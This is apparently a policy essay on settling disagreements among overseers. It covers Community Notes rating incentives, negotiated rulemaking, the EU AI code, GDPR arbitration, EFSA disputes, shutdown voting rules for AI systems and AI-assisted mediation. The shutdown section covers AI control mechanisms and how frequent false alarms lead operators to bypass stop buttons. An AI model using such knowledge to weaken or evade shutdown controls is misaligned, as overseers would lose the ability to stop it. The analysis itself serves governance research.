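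Choosing the groups is a political decision, because it determines whose objections can block a proposal. Dividing a panel by employer may miss the disagreement that matters. Bristow and colleagues gave a similar warning about inferring beliefs from a person's camp. If two safety officials trust the developer's tests and three do not, it may be more useful to group members by whether they trust the tests.

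Members of a small panel would also know how the bridging score worked, which would give them reasons to misreport their views. A safety official who could live with a compromise might reject it to obtain better terms. One official in a group of five controls a fifth of the votes and so has much more influence than a rater on X, who is one among thousands.

In September 2022, X began to score raters on whether they agreed with the final verdict on each note, and new contributors needed a good enough score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change. Among 1,202 people active both before and after it, the correlation between their ratings and how closely a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

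Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, though it could also mean that the raters had become fairer. In support of their interpretation, they found that raters who had lived through the change shifted more than those who joined later. But X also began displaying notes under posts across the main site at the same time, in November 2022, which may have attracted different notes and raters.

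Outsiders can also exploit the rule. Columbia Journalism Review described a note that refuted an unfounded claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained helpful status within about three hours. The account that had made the claim then asked its 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. The subscribers may have caused the change, but the timing alone does not prove it.

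Private ratings would protect panel members from pressure by colleagues or campaigners, but members would still have an incentive to bargain. The panel should also avoid judging members by how often they agree with its final decisions. Otherwise a member who sees a danger that both groups have missed would damage her own record by reporting it.

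## What happens when regulators write rules together with the affected parties?

Bridging picks out proposals that opposed groups both accept, but someone has to write them first. In negotiated rulemaking, a government agency drafts a rule together with the parties it would affect. Carey (2021) explains in *Negotiated Rulemaking* that if the parties agree on the text, the rule may be easier to implement and less likely to end up in court. The US Congress endorsed the method in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. The European Union chose a looser arrangement for writing detailed rules for developers of advanced AI. About 1,000 participants could comment on drafts, and independent chairs decided what to keep.

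### From the convener to the final rule

A US agency usually writes a proposed rule itself, publishes it, invites public comment and then issues a final version. Negotiation adds several steps before the proposal.

1. The agency may hire a convener, an impartial person who finds and interviews those whom the rule would affect and assesses whether a committee could work. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees* notes that anyone may ask to see her report.
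2. The agency decides whether to go ahead. The criteria in OpenJurist's *5 USC 563* include whether it has the resources and whether it will use any consensus as the basis for its proposal, as far as the law allows.
3. The agency announces the committee and its proposed members. People who think the committee leaves out their interests can apply to join. It normally has at most 25 members, at least one of them from the agency.
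4. The committee meets in public under a neutral facilitator, whom its members must approve. They exchange data, form working groups and bargain over the text.
5. If they agree, they send the agency a proposed rule. If not, they can report the points on which they did agree.
6. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public and issues the final rule.

The Act defines consensus as unanimous agreement among the interests on the committee, unless its members agree on another definition (Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 2015). Unanimity is hard to reach in a large group. If each of 25 members independently had a 95% chance of accepting a draft, all 25 would accept it only 28% of the time. If the committee allowed up to two objections, the draft would pass 87% of the time. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, report that the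 definition varies in practice. Of the participants interviewed about a group of EPA negotiations, 52% said consensus had meant unanimity, and 36% said it had meant something looser, such as a text they could live with.

Even when a committee agrees unanimously, the law does not require the agency to publish the committee's text as either a proposed or a final rule, according to *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. A party that gives ground on one point to win another may therefore lose what it bargained for. The American Water Works Association sat on a committee about drinking water and then sued over the final rule on collecting data, objecting to a monitoring procedure that it argued had not been in the proposal.

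### Time and lawsuits

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested the two main promises supporters had made for negotiated rulemaking, faster rules and fewer lawsuits. He found that federal agencies had negotiated 35 final rules between 1983 and 1996, or 0.07% of all the final rules they issued. The EPA had produced 12 of them, more than any other agency, so he compared those with the rules it had written in the usual way.

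| | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time | 777 days | 872 days |
| Challenged in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 26% of all EPA rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

Negotiation saved about three months on average, but Coglianese would have found no saving if he had included three negotiated rules that were still unfinished. His findings on lawsuits were more surprising, because many officials and scholars believed that 80% of EPA rules were challenged in court. He traced that figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it.

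Philip Harter, a lawyer who had done much to develop negotiated rulemaking, disputed how Coglianese had measured the time it took. According to Freeman and Langbein's summary, Harter argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates for negotiated rules and had treated an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. With these corrections, Harter calculated that negotiation cut the time by about 32%. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese replied that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research and that none of his criticisms undercut the original findings.

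With only 12 rules, small choices about counting make a large difference, so the data can't show whether negotiation saves time. In one negotiation, over protecting farmworkers from pesticides, one party withdrew, the rest failed to reach full consensus, and the rule took 2,528 days. The other 11 rules average 876 days, which is 21% faster than the comparison group. But Coglianese counted from the agency's public announcement of a negotiation, whereas the comparison figures came from internal files that often start earlier. For four negotiated rules that have both dates, using the internal files adds 131 days. Adding the same to all 12 rules, including the pesticide rule, would bring their average to 1,144 days, slightly slower than the comparison group.

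Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort, since a conventional rule may take three years because it sits untouched while staff work on something else. Coglianese cites an early EPA report that the agency's negotiators spent far more time on negotiated rules than managers ordinarily would on a single rule.

The figures on lawsuits are just as uncertain. If people challenged negotiated rules at the 35% rate for significant rules, chance alone would produce six or more challenges out of 12 about one time in five. So the data do not show that negotiation increases lawsuits, but they do not support the claim that it prevents them either.

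Harter replied that none of the challenged rules matched the consensus the participants had proposed, so the lawsuits might show only that the EPA had departed from the deal. That explanation fits the water association's complaint better than it fits some other cases. The Safe Buildings Alliance, an asbestos industry group, sued after signing a limited consensus statement on asbestos in schools. In a negotiation about chemical leaks, industry representatives overlooked an issue about compressors, which the industry later raised in a lawsuit. An EPA official told Coglianese that he had noticed the oversight at the time.

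The rule on wood furniture coatings shows a weakness that neither side's count measures, which is that a committee can agree on something that partly burdens people who are not on it. Environmental groups feared that furniture makers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, so the committee agreed to list some chemicals as "of potential concern". The furniture coatings industry did not use the listed chemicals, so the committee's members gave up little by agreeing. Three chemical industry associations that had not been on the committee then sued over the list, though the committee may well have been right about the chemicals.

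Lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether a rule is bad. Companies sometimes sue only because the filing deadline is short and they want to keep negotiating. Judges decided 29% of the challenges to EPA rules filed in the main appeals court between 1979 and 1990, and the parties dropped nearly half. A weak rule may go unchallenged if the people it fails to protect cannot afford a lawyer.

### What the participants thought

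Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein (1995) interviewed about 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations, seven of which had reached agreement. They later put the same questions to participants in six conventional rulemakings, which they had matched to the negotiated ones on subject, complexity and depth of disagreement.

People who had negotiated were more satisfied with both the process and the rule. Of these participants, 62% said they had gained technical information, a better grasp of the issues or knowledge of other parties' positions, compared with 17% in conventional rulemaking. However, they did not seem to have more influence over the agency. Freeman and Langbein treat the extra satisfaction as a "legitimacy benefit", meaning that those involved find the rule more acceptable, and recommend that agencies negotiate more often.

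These results are good evidence about how people experience negotiation, but successful negotiations are overrepresented in the sample. Coglianese notes that only six of the 101 people interviewed in the first round came from the negotiation that failed, and that the researchers dropped the farmworker case because its participants were hard to locate. Langbein also co-wrote the article that recommends the method, with research support from the EPA.

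The interviews also show that the burden of taking part was uneven. Large businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research for a negotiation, while state governments spent $2,260, although spending varied too much for these averages to be statistically reliable. Environmental groups reported using 50% of their available resources, compared with an average of 26% for all participants. Some 41% of environmental representatives thought they had had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of general business representatives.

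Freeman and Langbein found similar gaps in conventional rulemaking and concluded that negotiation had not widened them. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, again found inequality in both processes, but concluded that negotiated rules might have more unequal outcomes than conventional ones.

None of this research measures whether negotiation produces better rules. Participants thought it did, but they judged partly by what their own organisations had gained, and nobody interviewed the people whose air and water the rules would affect. A direct test would compare the results of negotiated and conventional rules, such as how far emissions fell and at what cost. That would be difficult because agencies choose which rules to negotiate and may choose those on which agreement already looks likely.

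### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but it leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the law.

The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. It divided the work among four groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with assessing, reducing and governing "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, served as chairs and vice-chairs.

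The chairs wrote a draft, participants commented in writing and in meetings, and the chairs revised it. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal target. Participants did not have to agree on the text or vote on it.

One of the hardest arguments was over which systemic risks every signatory must assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that companies could consider, leaving four compulsory categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Campaign groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. The final code kept the four categories but gave the critics part of what they wanted by requiring companies to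 consider risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, when they look for other systemic risks. A company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

The critics blamed industry pressure for the change. A legal argument also supported it. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. The sequence of drafts doesn't show whether industry pressure or the legal argument mattered more to the chairs.

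Critics had firmer grounds for complaining about access. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the chairs had held separate workshops with AI companies, while most other participants competed for attention in very large online meetings. The AI Act itself allows the AI Office to invite companies and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process". The organisers could reasonably say that only the companies knew whether a measure was technically workable, but that also made it hard for anyone else to check a company's claim that a measure was unworkable.

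By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office says it will check whether signatories keep to the code. A signatory offering a model in the EU that is as capable of cyberattacks as Astra must assess that risk and send the office a report. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, must show that they comply in some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the code,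 so the code can serve as a benchmark for them too. After two months of enforcement, it is too early to tell how strictly the office will apply the code.

### A veto or a right to comment

The American and European procedures give the parties different ways to influence the text.

| | Negotiated rulemaking | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Usually up to 25 committee members | About 1,000 |
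| Who settles the draft | The committee, by consensus | Independent chairs, after consultation |
| What an objector can do | Block the consensus | Comment; a company can also refuse to sign |
| Legal result | A binding rule, once the agency issues it | A voluntary way to comply with binding law |

On a US committee that requires unanimity, a small environmental group has the same formal veto as an oil company. The veto's value depends on what would happen if the talks failed, because the agency could then write the rule alone. A group that expects a stricter rule from the agency can hold out, while one that expects a weaker rule has to compromise. The environmental group must also pay for staff to attend months of meetings before it can use its veto.

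Commenting on the EU code took far fewer resources, so far more organisations could take part. But the companies still had leverage that the others lacked, because a voluntary code achieves little if no major developer signs it. The chairs therefore had more reason to worry about losing Google or OpenAI than a human rights group. Campaigners could leave in protest, but the code could work without them, so they had to rely on persuading the chairs or on members of Parliament who could embarrass the Commission.

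The two procedures also tend to produce different rules. A committee that needs unanimity may drop a subject on which nobody will compromise, write something vague, or find a trade like the one over furniture coatings. Chairs can decide such a question and keep the text coherent, as they did when they settled the list of four compulsory risks despite continuing objections. But a participant who loses the argument has not agreed to the result and may keep contesting it.

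Organisers could reduce the inequality in either procedure. The 1990 Act lets agencies pay the expenses of members who could not otherwise afford to take part, and 13% of those interviewed about the EPA negotiations reported receiving money from the agency. With a chair-led code, the organisers could publish what each company said in its private workshops and the chairs' reasons for every major change. With that information, campaigners could have answered the argument that persuaded the chairs to move discrimination off the compulsory list.

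## Who decides when overseers still disagree?

The chairs of the EU's AI code could end an argument because the participants had no vote. National regulators are harder to overrule because each has its own legal powers. Yet a company that operates across Europe needs one answer from all of them. The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), settles their disagreements by arbitration. If the regulators cannot agree on a case, a board on which they all sit takes a binding vote.

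### How Article 65 works

The lead authority in a case is normally the regulator in the country where the company has its main European base. For many large American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Regulators in other countries that the case substantially affects are "concerned authorities". The European Data Protection Board's *Article 65 FAQ* (2021) gives the procedure for settling a dispute between them:

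1. The lead authority investigates and sends the others a draft decision.
2. They have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". If nobody objects, the lead authority can adopt its draft.
3. If the lead authority intends to follow an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object to that.
4. If it rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board.
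5. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and may take a second month if the case is complex.
6. If it still has no decision, it votes within two more weeks by simple majority. The chair's vote breaks a tie.
7. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the ruling, at most a month after the Board notifies it.

If only the 27 national authorities voted, a ruling would need 18 votes in the first two months and 14 after that. Ten authorities could therefore delay a ruling but not prevent it. The higher initial threshold gives a narrow majority a reason to seek wider support, although that majority could also just wait for the threshold to drop.

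The Board rules only on points that objectors raise. An objection must concern whether the company broke the law or whether the proposed action complies with it. It must also give legal and factual arguments and show why the draft would create significant risks. The Board does not consider the merits of an objection that fails this test, so a regulator with a sound complaint can lose by arguing it badly.

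### WhatsApp and Meta

In December 2018, Ireland opened an inquiry into whether the messaging service WhatsApp had properly told people how it used their data, including non-users whose numbers were in a user's contacts. Ireland's draft decision of December 2020 proposed a fine of €30–50 million. Eight authorities from seven countries objected, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021).

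The Irish regulator offered several compromises in April 2021. One of its explanations persuaded Italy to withdraw an objection, but no single compromise satisfied everyone else. Ireland referred the dispute to the Board in June, more than five months after circulating the draft, and the Board ruled 55 days later.

The argument over the fine involved several kinds of disagreement. Hungary believed that WhatsApp had deliberately given people incomplete information, while Ireland thought it had been negligent. This was a disagreement about facts, though evidence of a company's intentions is seldom conclusive. Germany called the proposed fine "hardly noticeable" and wanted one that cost the company at least several percent of its annual profit. Ireland replied that, under the law, turnover determines the maximum fine, but the amount depends mainly on other factors, such as how serious the breach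 is. The authorities also disagreed about the law on linked breaches. The Board ruled that a regulator must take all of them into account when setting a fine, not just the worst one.

The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* records that the Board clearly instructed the commission to reassess and increase its proposed fine. The Board left the new amount to the commission, which had proposed between €30 million and €50 million and then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

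In a later case, Ireland found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had unlawfully sent Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland proposed suspending the transfers without imposing a fine. The Data Protection Commission reported that all the other authorities accepted the finding and the suspension, but four of the 47 objected to the choice of penalties. The Board ordered Ireland to impose a fine and to start its calculation at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to the European Data Protection Board's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook*. The resulting fine was the largest under the GDPR up to that time.

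| Case | Irish draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Meta's data transfers, 2023 | No fine | €1.2 billion |

One objector can force a vote but needs the support of many other regulators to win it. The four objectors in the Meta case must have gained the support of authorities that had not objected to the draft. It would therefore have been a mistake to assume that the 43 authorities that had not objected were on Ireland's side, and a committee chair who treats silence as agreement could make the same mistake.

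The Board also settled disputes over Meta's personalised advertising in December 2022. Ireland's regulator thought Meta's contract with its users might permit this use of their data. Ten authorities disagreed, and others wanted higher fines, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission fines Facebook-parent company Meta €390m*. The Irish regulator adopted the Board's legal assessment and fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram.

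It's hard to say whether these rulings were better than the drafts, because there is no correct fine to compare them with. Critics of the Irish regulator argue that a country that gains jobs and tax revenue from technology companies has a reason to treat them gently. A vote by all the authorities reduces that problem. But most of the countries voting would lose little if an excessive fine drove a company out of Ireland, so they may be biased towards severity.

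### Challenges in court and earlier consultation

The Board's rulings bind the regulators, but a court can annul them. Ireland's regulator challenged the part of the advertising rulings in which the Board told it to open a new investigation. The EU's General Court rejected that challenge in January 2025.

WhatsApp also asked the General Court to annul the ruling against it. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case because the ruling was only an intermediate step and WhatsApp could challenge Ireland's final decision in a national court. The Court of Justice, which hears appeals from the General Court, reversed this in February 2026. It explained in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that the Board's ruling had directly changed the company's legal position because it left the national authorities no discretion. Four and a half years after the Board's vote,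 the court sent the case back for a decision on whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

A new EU regulation on cross-border cases, which will apply from April 2027, is meant to prevent some disputes from reaching the Board. Early in an investigation, the lead authority will have to send the other authorities a summary of the main issues so they can comment before it commits to a draft. Similarly, peer reviewers must follow a SSHAC earthquake study from the start. The regulation also sets a normal limit of 15 months for an investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Ireland's WhatsApp draft took just over two years, so it would have missed the normal limit but met the extended one.

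Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission decides when national authorities disagree. A national authority that finds a dangerous AI system can restrict it or remove it from its own market, and must tell the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. If another authority objects, the Commission consults the authority that acted and the company, then decides, normally within six months of the notification. It can require every country to restrict the system or tell the first country to lift its restriction. For systems alleged to fall under one of the Act's bans, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

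Letting the Commission decide alone avoids the need to find 18 votes, but a national authority that thinks the Commission is wrong cannot outvote it. The Commission also enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, so national regulators would not use this procedure to settle a dispute about a developer's duties for such a model.

### Publishing the disagreement

Two scientific bodies may not need to agree if someone else will make the decision. Article 30 of the founding regulation of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks from food for the EU, requires it to look for conflicts between its opinions and those of similar bodies. When EFSA finds one, it must first contact the other body and make sure they have shared all relevant evidence. If they still differ on a substantial point and the other body is an EU agency, the two must either resolve the conflict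 or publish a joint document explaining what they dispute and where the data are uncertain. A similar duty applies to conflicts with national bodies.

In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the European Medicines Agency disagreed over bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings. EFSA cut the amount it considered safe to consume every day over a lifetime from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2. It relied mainly on research in which mice exposed to the chemical had a higher share of a type of immune cell linked to inflammation. The European Medicines Agency objected that nobody had shown that this increase harmed animals or people. Discussion did not settle the point, so the two agencies had to publish a joint report.

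Germany's risk assessment institute also disagreed, and proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The geometric mean of the two limits is about 6 nanograms, which neither side's reasoning supports. The published documents are more useful than an average because they show that the scientists disagree about how much proof they need before treating an early biological change as a sign of harm. More data could help, but the right limit also depends on whether it is worse to restrict a harmless chemical or permit a dangerous one.

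The Commission had to decide despite the disagreement, and in December 2024 it banned bisphenol A in most materials that touch food, citing EFSA's assessment. Publishing the disagreement had let manufacturers and campaigners see the objections to the evidence behind the ban, though it had not shown which agency was right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared with Yoshua Bengio as chair, also describes disagreements instead of putting them to a vote. For instance, it sets out specialists' competing views on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. A minister who reads that experts disagree still does not know whether they are split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. Publishing each contributor's probability and reasons would show the size of the split, although some contributors might be less frank if they were named.

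### How many overseers should it take to stop a system?

Overseers can publish a disagreement about bisphenol A and let the argument continue for months. But if they disagree about whether a running system is about to cause serious harm, the system stays on while the question is open. They therefore need a decision rule that states how many of them must agree before the system stops.

Suppose five overseers judge independently. Each detects a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no danger.

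| Overseers needed to stop the system | Real dangers that lead to a stop | Safe cases that lead to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 99.97% | 23% |
| Any 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 (a majority) | 94% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.003% |
| All 5 | 33% | Almost none |

A majority is less suitable here than in ordinary votes because it misses about 6% of real dangers. Requiring only two overseers to raise an alarm cuts that to 0.7% and still avoids nearly all false alarms. Condorcet's theorem supports a majority when missed dangers and false alarms matter equally.

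The best rule depends on how often danger occurs and how costly it is to miss. Let *q* be the share of reviews in which the danger is real, and let *M* be the cost of missing it, measured in needless stops. Letting one overseer stop the system, instead of requiring two, is worthwhile if

*q* × 0.0064 × *M* > (1 − *q*) × 0.204.

The left side is the benefit of catching more dangers, and the right side is the harm from more false alarms. If one review in 100 involves a real danger, the one-person rule is best only if missing a danger is more than about 3,150 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The two-person rule is best if a miss is between 41 and 3,150 times as bad, and a majority is best if it is between about half and 41 times as bad. An overseer of a technology that could kill thousands of people might well choose the one-person rule, but an overseer of a customer-service program would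 not.

Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore them. In 1,000 such reviews, the one-person rule would produce about 234 stops, only ten of them for a real danger. Under the two-person rule, ten of 32 stops would be for a real danger. After more than 200 needless stops, operators may start looking for ways to bypass the button.

In *ARCHES*, Critch and Krueger suggest that some AI systems should need the consent of every overseer before shutting down, and that others should stop on the order of any one. Their Direction 25 is research on "shareable execution control", which would give each party control over some part of how a system runs. For example, two institutes that distrust each other could each let the other limit how it uses a new technology. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hiring committee, which will usually reject a candidate if one member is strongly opposed,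 partly because her objection may point to a problem that the whole company would face.

A simple example is a computer that runs only after several users have entered passwords. Any one user can prevent it from running by refusing. If the computer instead needed several passwords to shut down, any one user could keep it running. Designers therefore need to decide what happens when an overseer does nothing. If the system needs renewed consent every day, it will stop when an overseer is ill as well as when one objects.

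A dishonest overseer does the most damage when any one overseer can stop a system or when all must agree to stop it. Suppose one of the five would stop a safe system 30% of the time because her employer profits from the delay. The rate of needless stops rises from 23% to 43% if any one overseer can stop the system, but only from 2.3% to 6.5% if it takes two. If the rule requires all five, an overseer who never votes to stop can block every shutdown. Critch and Krueger warn that someone malicious could threaten to shut down a system that society depends on. They recommend giving the power to shut down such systems only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and making that power revocable. They also see this danger as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

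Shared evidence weakens these rules, just as it weakens an ordinary majority vote. If all five overseers rely on the same test report in half the cases, and the report is as accurate as any one of them, the one-person rule misses one real danger in ten instead of about one in 3,000.

Critch and Krueger worry that overseers who doubt a system, or disagree about whether it is working correctly, might stop it so often that it becomes useless. Better ways of explaining the system and settling disagreements would help. An organisation could also let one overseer pause a system briefly but require two or three to keep it off. This works best if the pause disrupts little and the group can run a test that settles the disagreement before the pause ends.

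### Do tie-breakers make better decisions?

Breast screening provides much evidence on arbitration because further tests soon show whether many suspicions were correct. In England, two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third reader or a small group commonly decides whether to recall the woman for tests. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018) analysed a year of results for 805,206 women at 33 centres that used arbitration. The centres recalled 4.08% of the women. They would have recalled 4.76% if the first reader had decided alone, and 6.19% if either reader's suspicion had been enough.

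The second reader also found 627 cancers that the first had missed, or 8.9% of the 7,055 that the centres detected. Two readers and an arbitrator therefore found more cancers than the first reader alone would have, while recalling fewer women. However, the total counts only cancers found at screening, so it leaves out any that an arbitrator wrongly dismissed.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system first judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they differ, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would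 be rearrested.

The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because people who saw the AI's recommendation usually stuck to their own first answer.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Tie-breaker | Person advised by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: share who sided with it | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong: share who rejected its answer | 47% | 80% |

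The tie-breakers did much worse when the AI was wrong, because people who judge separately often make the same mistakes as the AI. Across all cases, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those two differences stayed the same, the procedure would lose its advantage if the AI were right in fewer than about 53% of cases. The AI might be right less often than that when an overseer refers only unusual or deceptive cases to a panel.

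The choice of tie-breaker also matters. If people are right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

The terms cover the cases in which both first judges are right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the tie-breaker must also be right. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two judges differ. With *h* at 70% and *a* at 80%, accuracy is 83%, slightly better than the AI alone. When the task was identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula then gives only 69%, because a tie-breaker who is almost guessing overrules many of the AI's correct answers.

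In the data, skilled tie-breakers helped the weakest third of decision-makers most. Working with one made their decisions 17 points more accurate than AI advice did, while a weak tie-breaker made them about a point less accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for tie-breaking, since the first two judges disagreed in only 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The researchers simulated tie-breaking by combining judgements that people had already made alone, so none of the tie-breakers knew they were settling a dispute. A real arbitrator usually knows that two colleagues have disagreed and often hears their reasons, which could help her find the error or lead her to side with the more senior colleague. The tasks also had known answers, so the results support using an independent third judge for questions of fact, but do not show who should settle a disagreement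 about acceptable risk.

### The science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967 that a court-like institution should settle scientific disputes that affect public policy. A presidential advisory task force that he chaired developed the idea in 1976. Each side would choose an advocate, called a case manager, to list the factual claims that supported its position. The other side would accept or challenge each claim. The two case managers would try to settle the challenged claims through mediation and argue any that remained unsettled before a panel of judges. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome. They would publish their conclusions on the facts but would not recommend policy.

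Kantrowitz wanted to stop experts from passing off their political preferences as science. The procedure would also have given both sides a list of facts they agreed on before the hearing began. The release committee, for example, could have used it to get a ruling on whether a determined attacker could defeat the model's safeguards, but the members would still have had to decide whether a 1% risk was acceptable.

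The task force recommended an experiment, and senior officials and many scientists supported the idea, but no government set up a permanent science court. Critics doubted that judges could separate facts from values neatly. To rule on whether bisphenol A is harmful, for instance, a court would first have to decide whether a change in immune cells counts as harm. Others feared that courtroom tactics would favour skilful advocates, or that an official verdict would discourage scientists from pursuing a view that might later prove correct.

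Minnesota came close to holding a science court in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one on the health and safety effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were trying to keep off their land. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line and why it had to run through farmland. They and the power companies never agreed on the terms, so the court did not meet. Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone, who studied the dispute, saw it as a warning that a hearing limited to scientific facts could push aside the political questions that people cared about most.

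Either side could refuse to take part, and neither had much reason to agree. The companies already had permission to build and would have risked an unfavourable verdict, and the hearing left out the farmers' main complaints. Ireland could not refuse in the WhatsApp case, because the GDPR obliged it to refer the dispute to the Board and follow the ruling.

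## Can AI systems help overseers settle disagreements?

Under Kantrowitz's plan for a science court, the two case managers would have tried mediation before arguing in front of judges. A mediator helps the parties find something they all accept, but has no power to decide. AI systems can now do part of a mediator's work by drafting a text for a divided group. Researchers have also had AI systems debate factual questions with each other to help a less expert judge choose between their answers.

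### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test of AI mediation, with 5,734 people in the UK. The system, called the Habermas Machine, was built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to each other.

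1. Each participant privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting formula picks the winner. The system repeats this to produce several statements.
3. The participants rank those statements, and the same formula selects one.
4. Each participant privately criticises it, and the system drafts revised statements using the criticisms.
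5. The participants rank the revisions, then choose between the best revision and the original winner.

The formula, called the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs so that similar ones do not split the vote. Suppose three of five overseers want a 60-day trial of a new model and two want to hold it back. The system offers three near-identical drafts for a trial and one for holding. If each overseer votes for a single draft, each trial draft might get one vote, and the holding draft would win with two. In paired comparisons, every trial draft beats the holding draft three to two.

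To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system could replace an experienced mediator. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

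Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points to this lead, so the average effect is equal to one such switch in every five discussions. The lead did not change in another 75 groups, where people read each other's opinions but no group statement. However, groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from private mediation itself, whoever does it.

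Tessler and colleagues checked whether the system simply sided with the majority. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revision. But the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20–26%. If a lone overseer has correctly seen a danger, a shift toward the majority moves the group away from the correct view.

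The experiment couldn't show whether people moved towards the truth, because questions about the voting age have no correct answer to check against. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it gives participants no information and relies on them to be informed already. The researchers' online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population also left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. If five overseers misread a test report in the same way, the system could write a clear and fair statement of their views that repeats the mistake.

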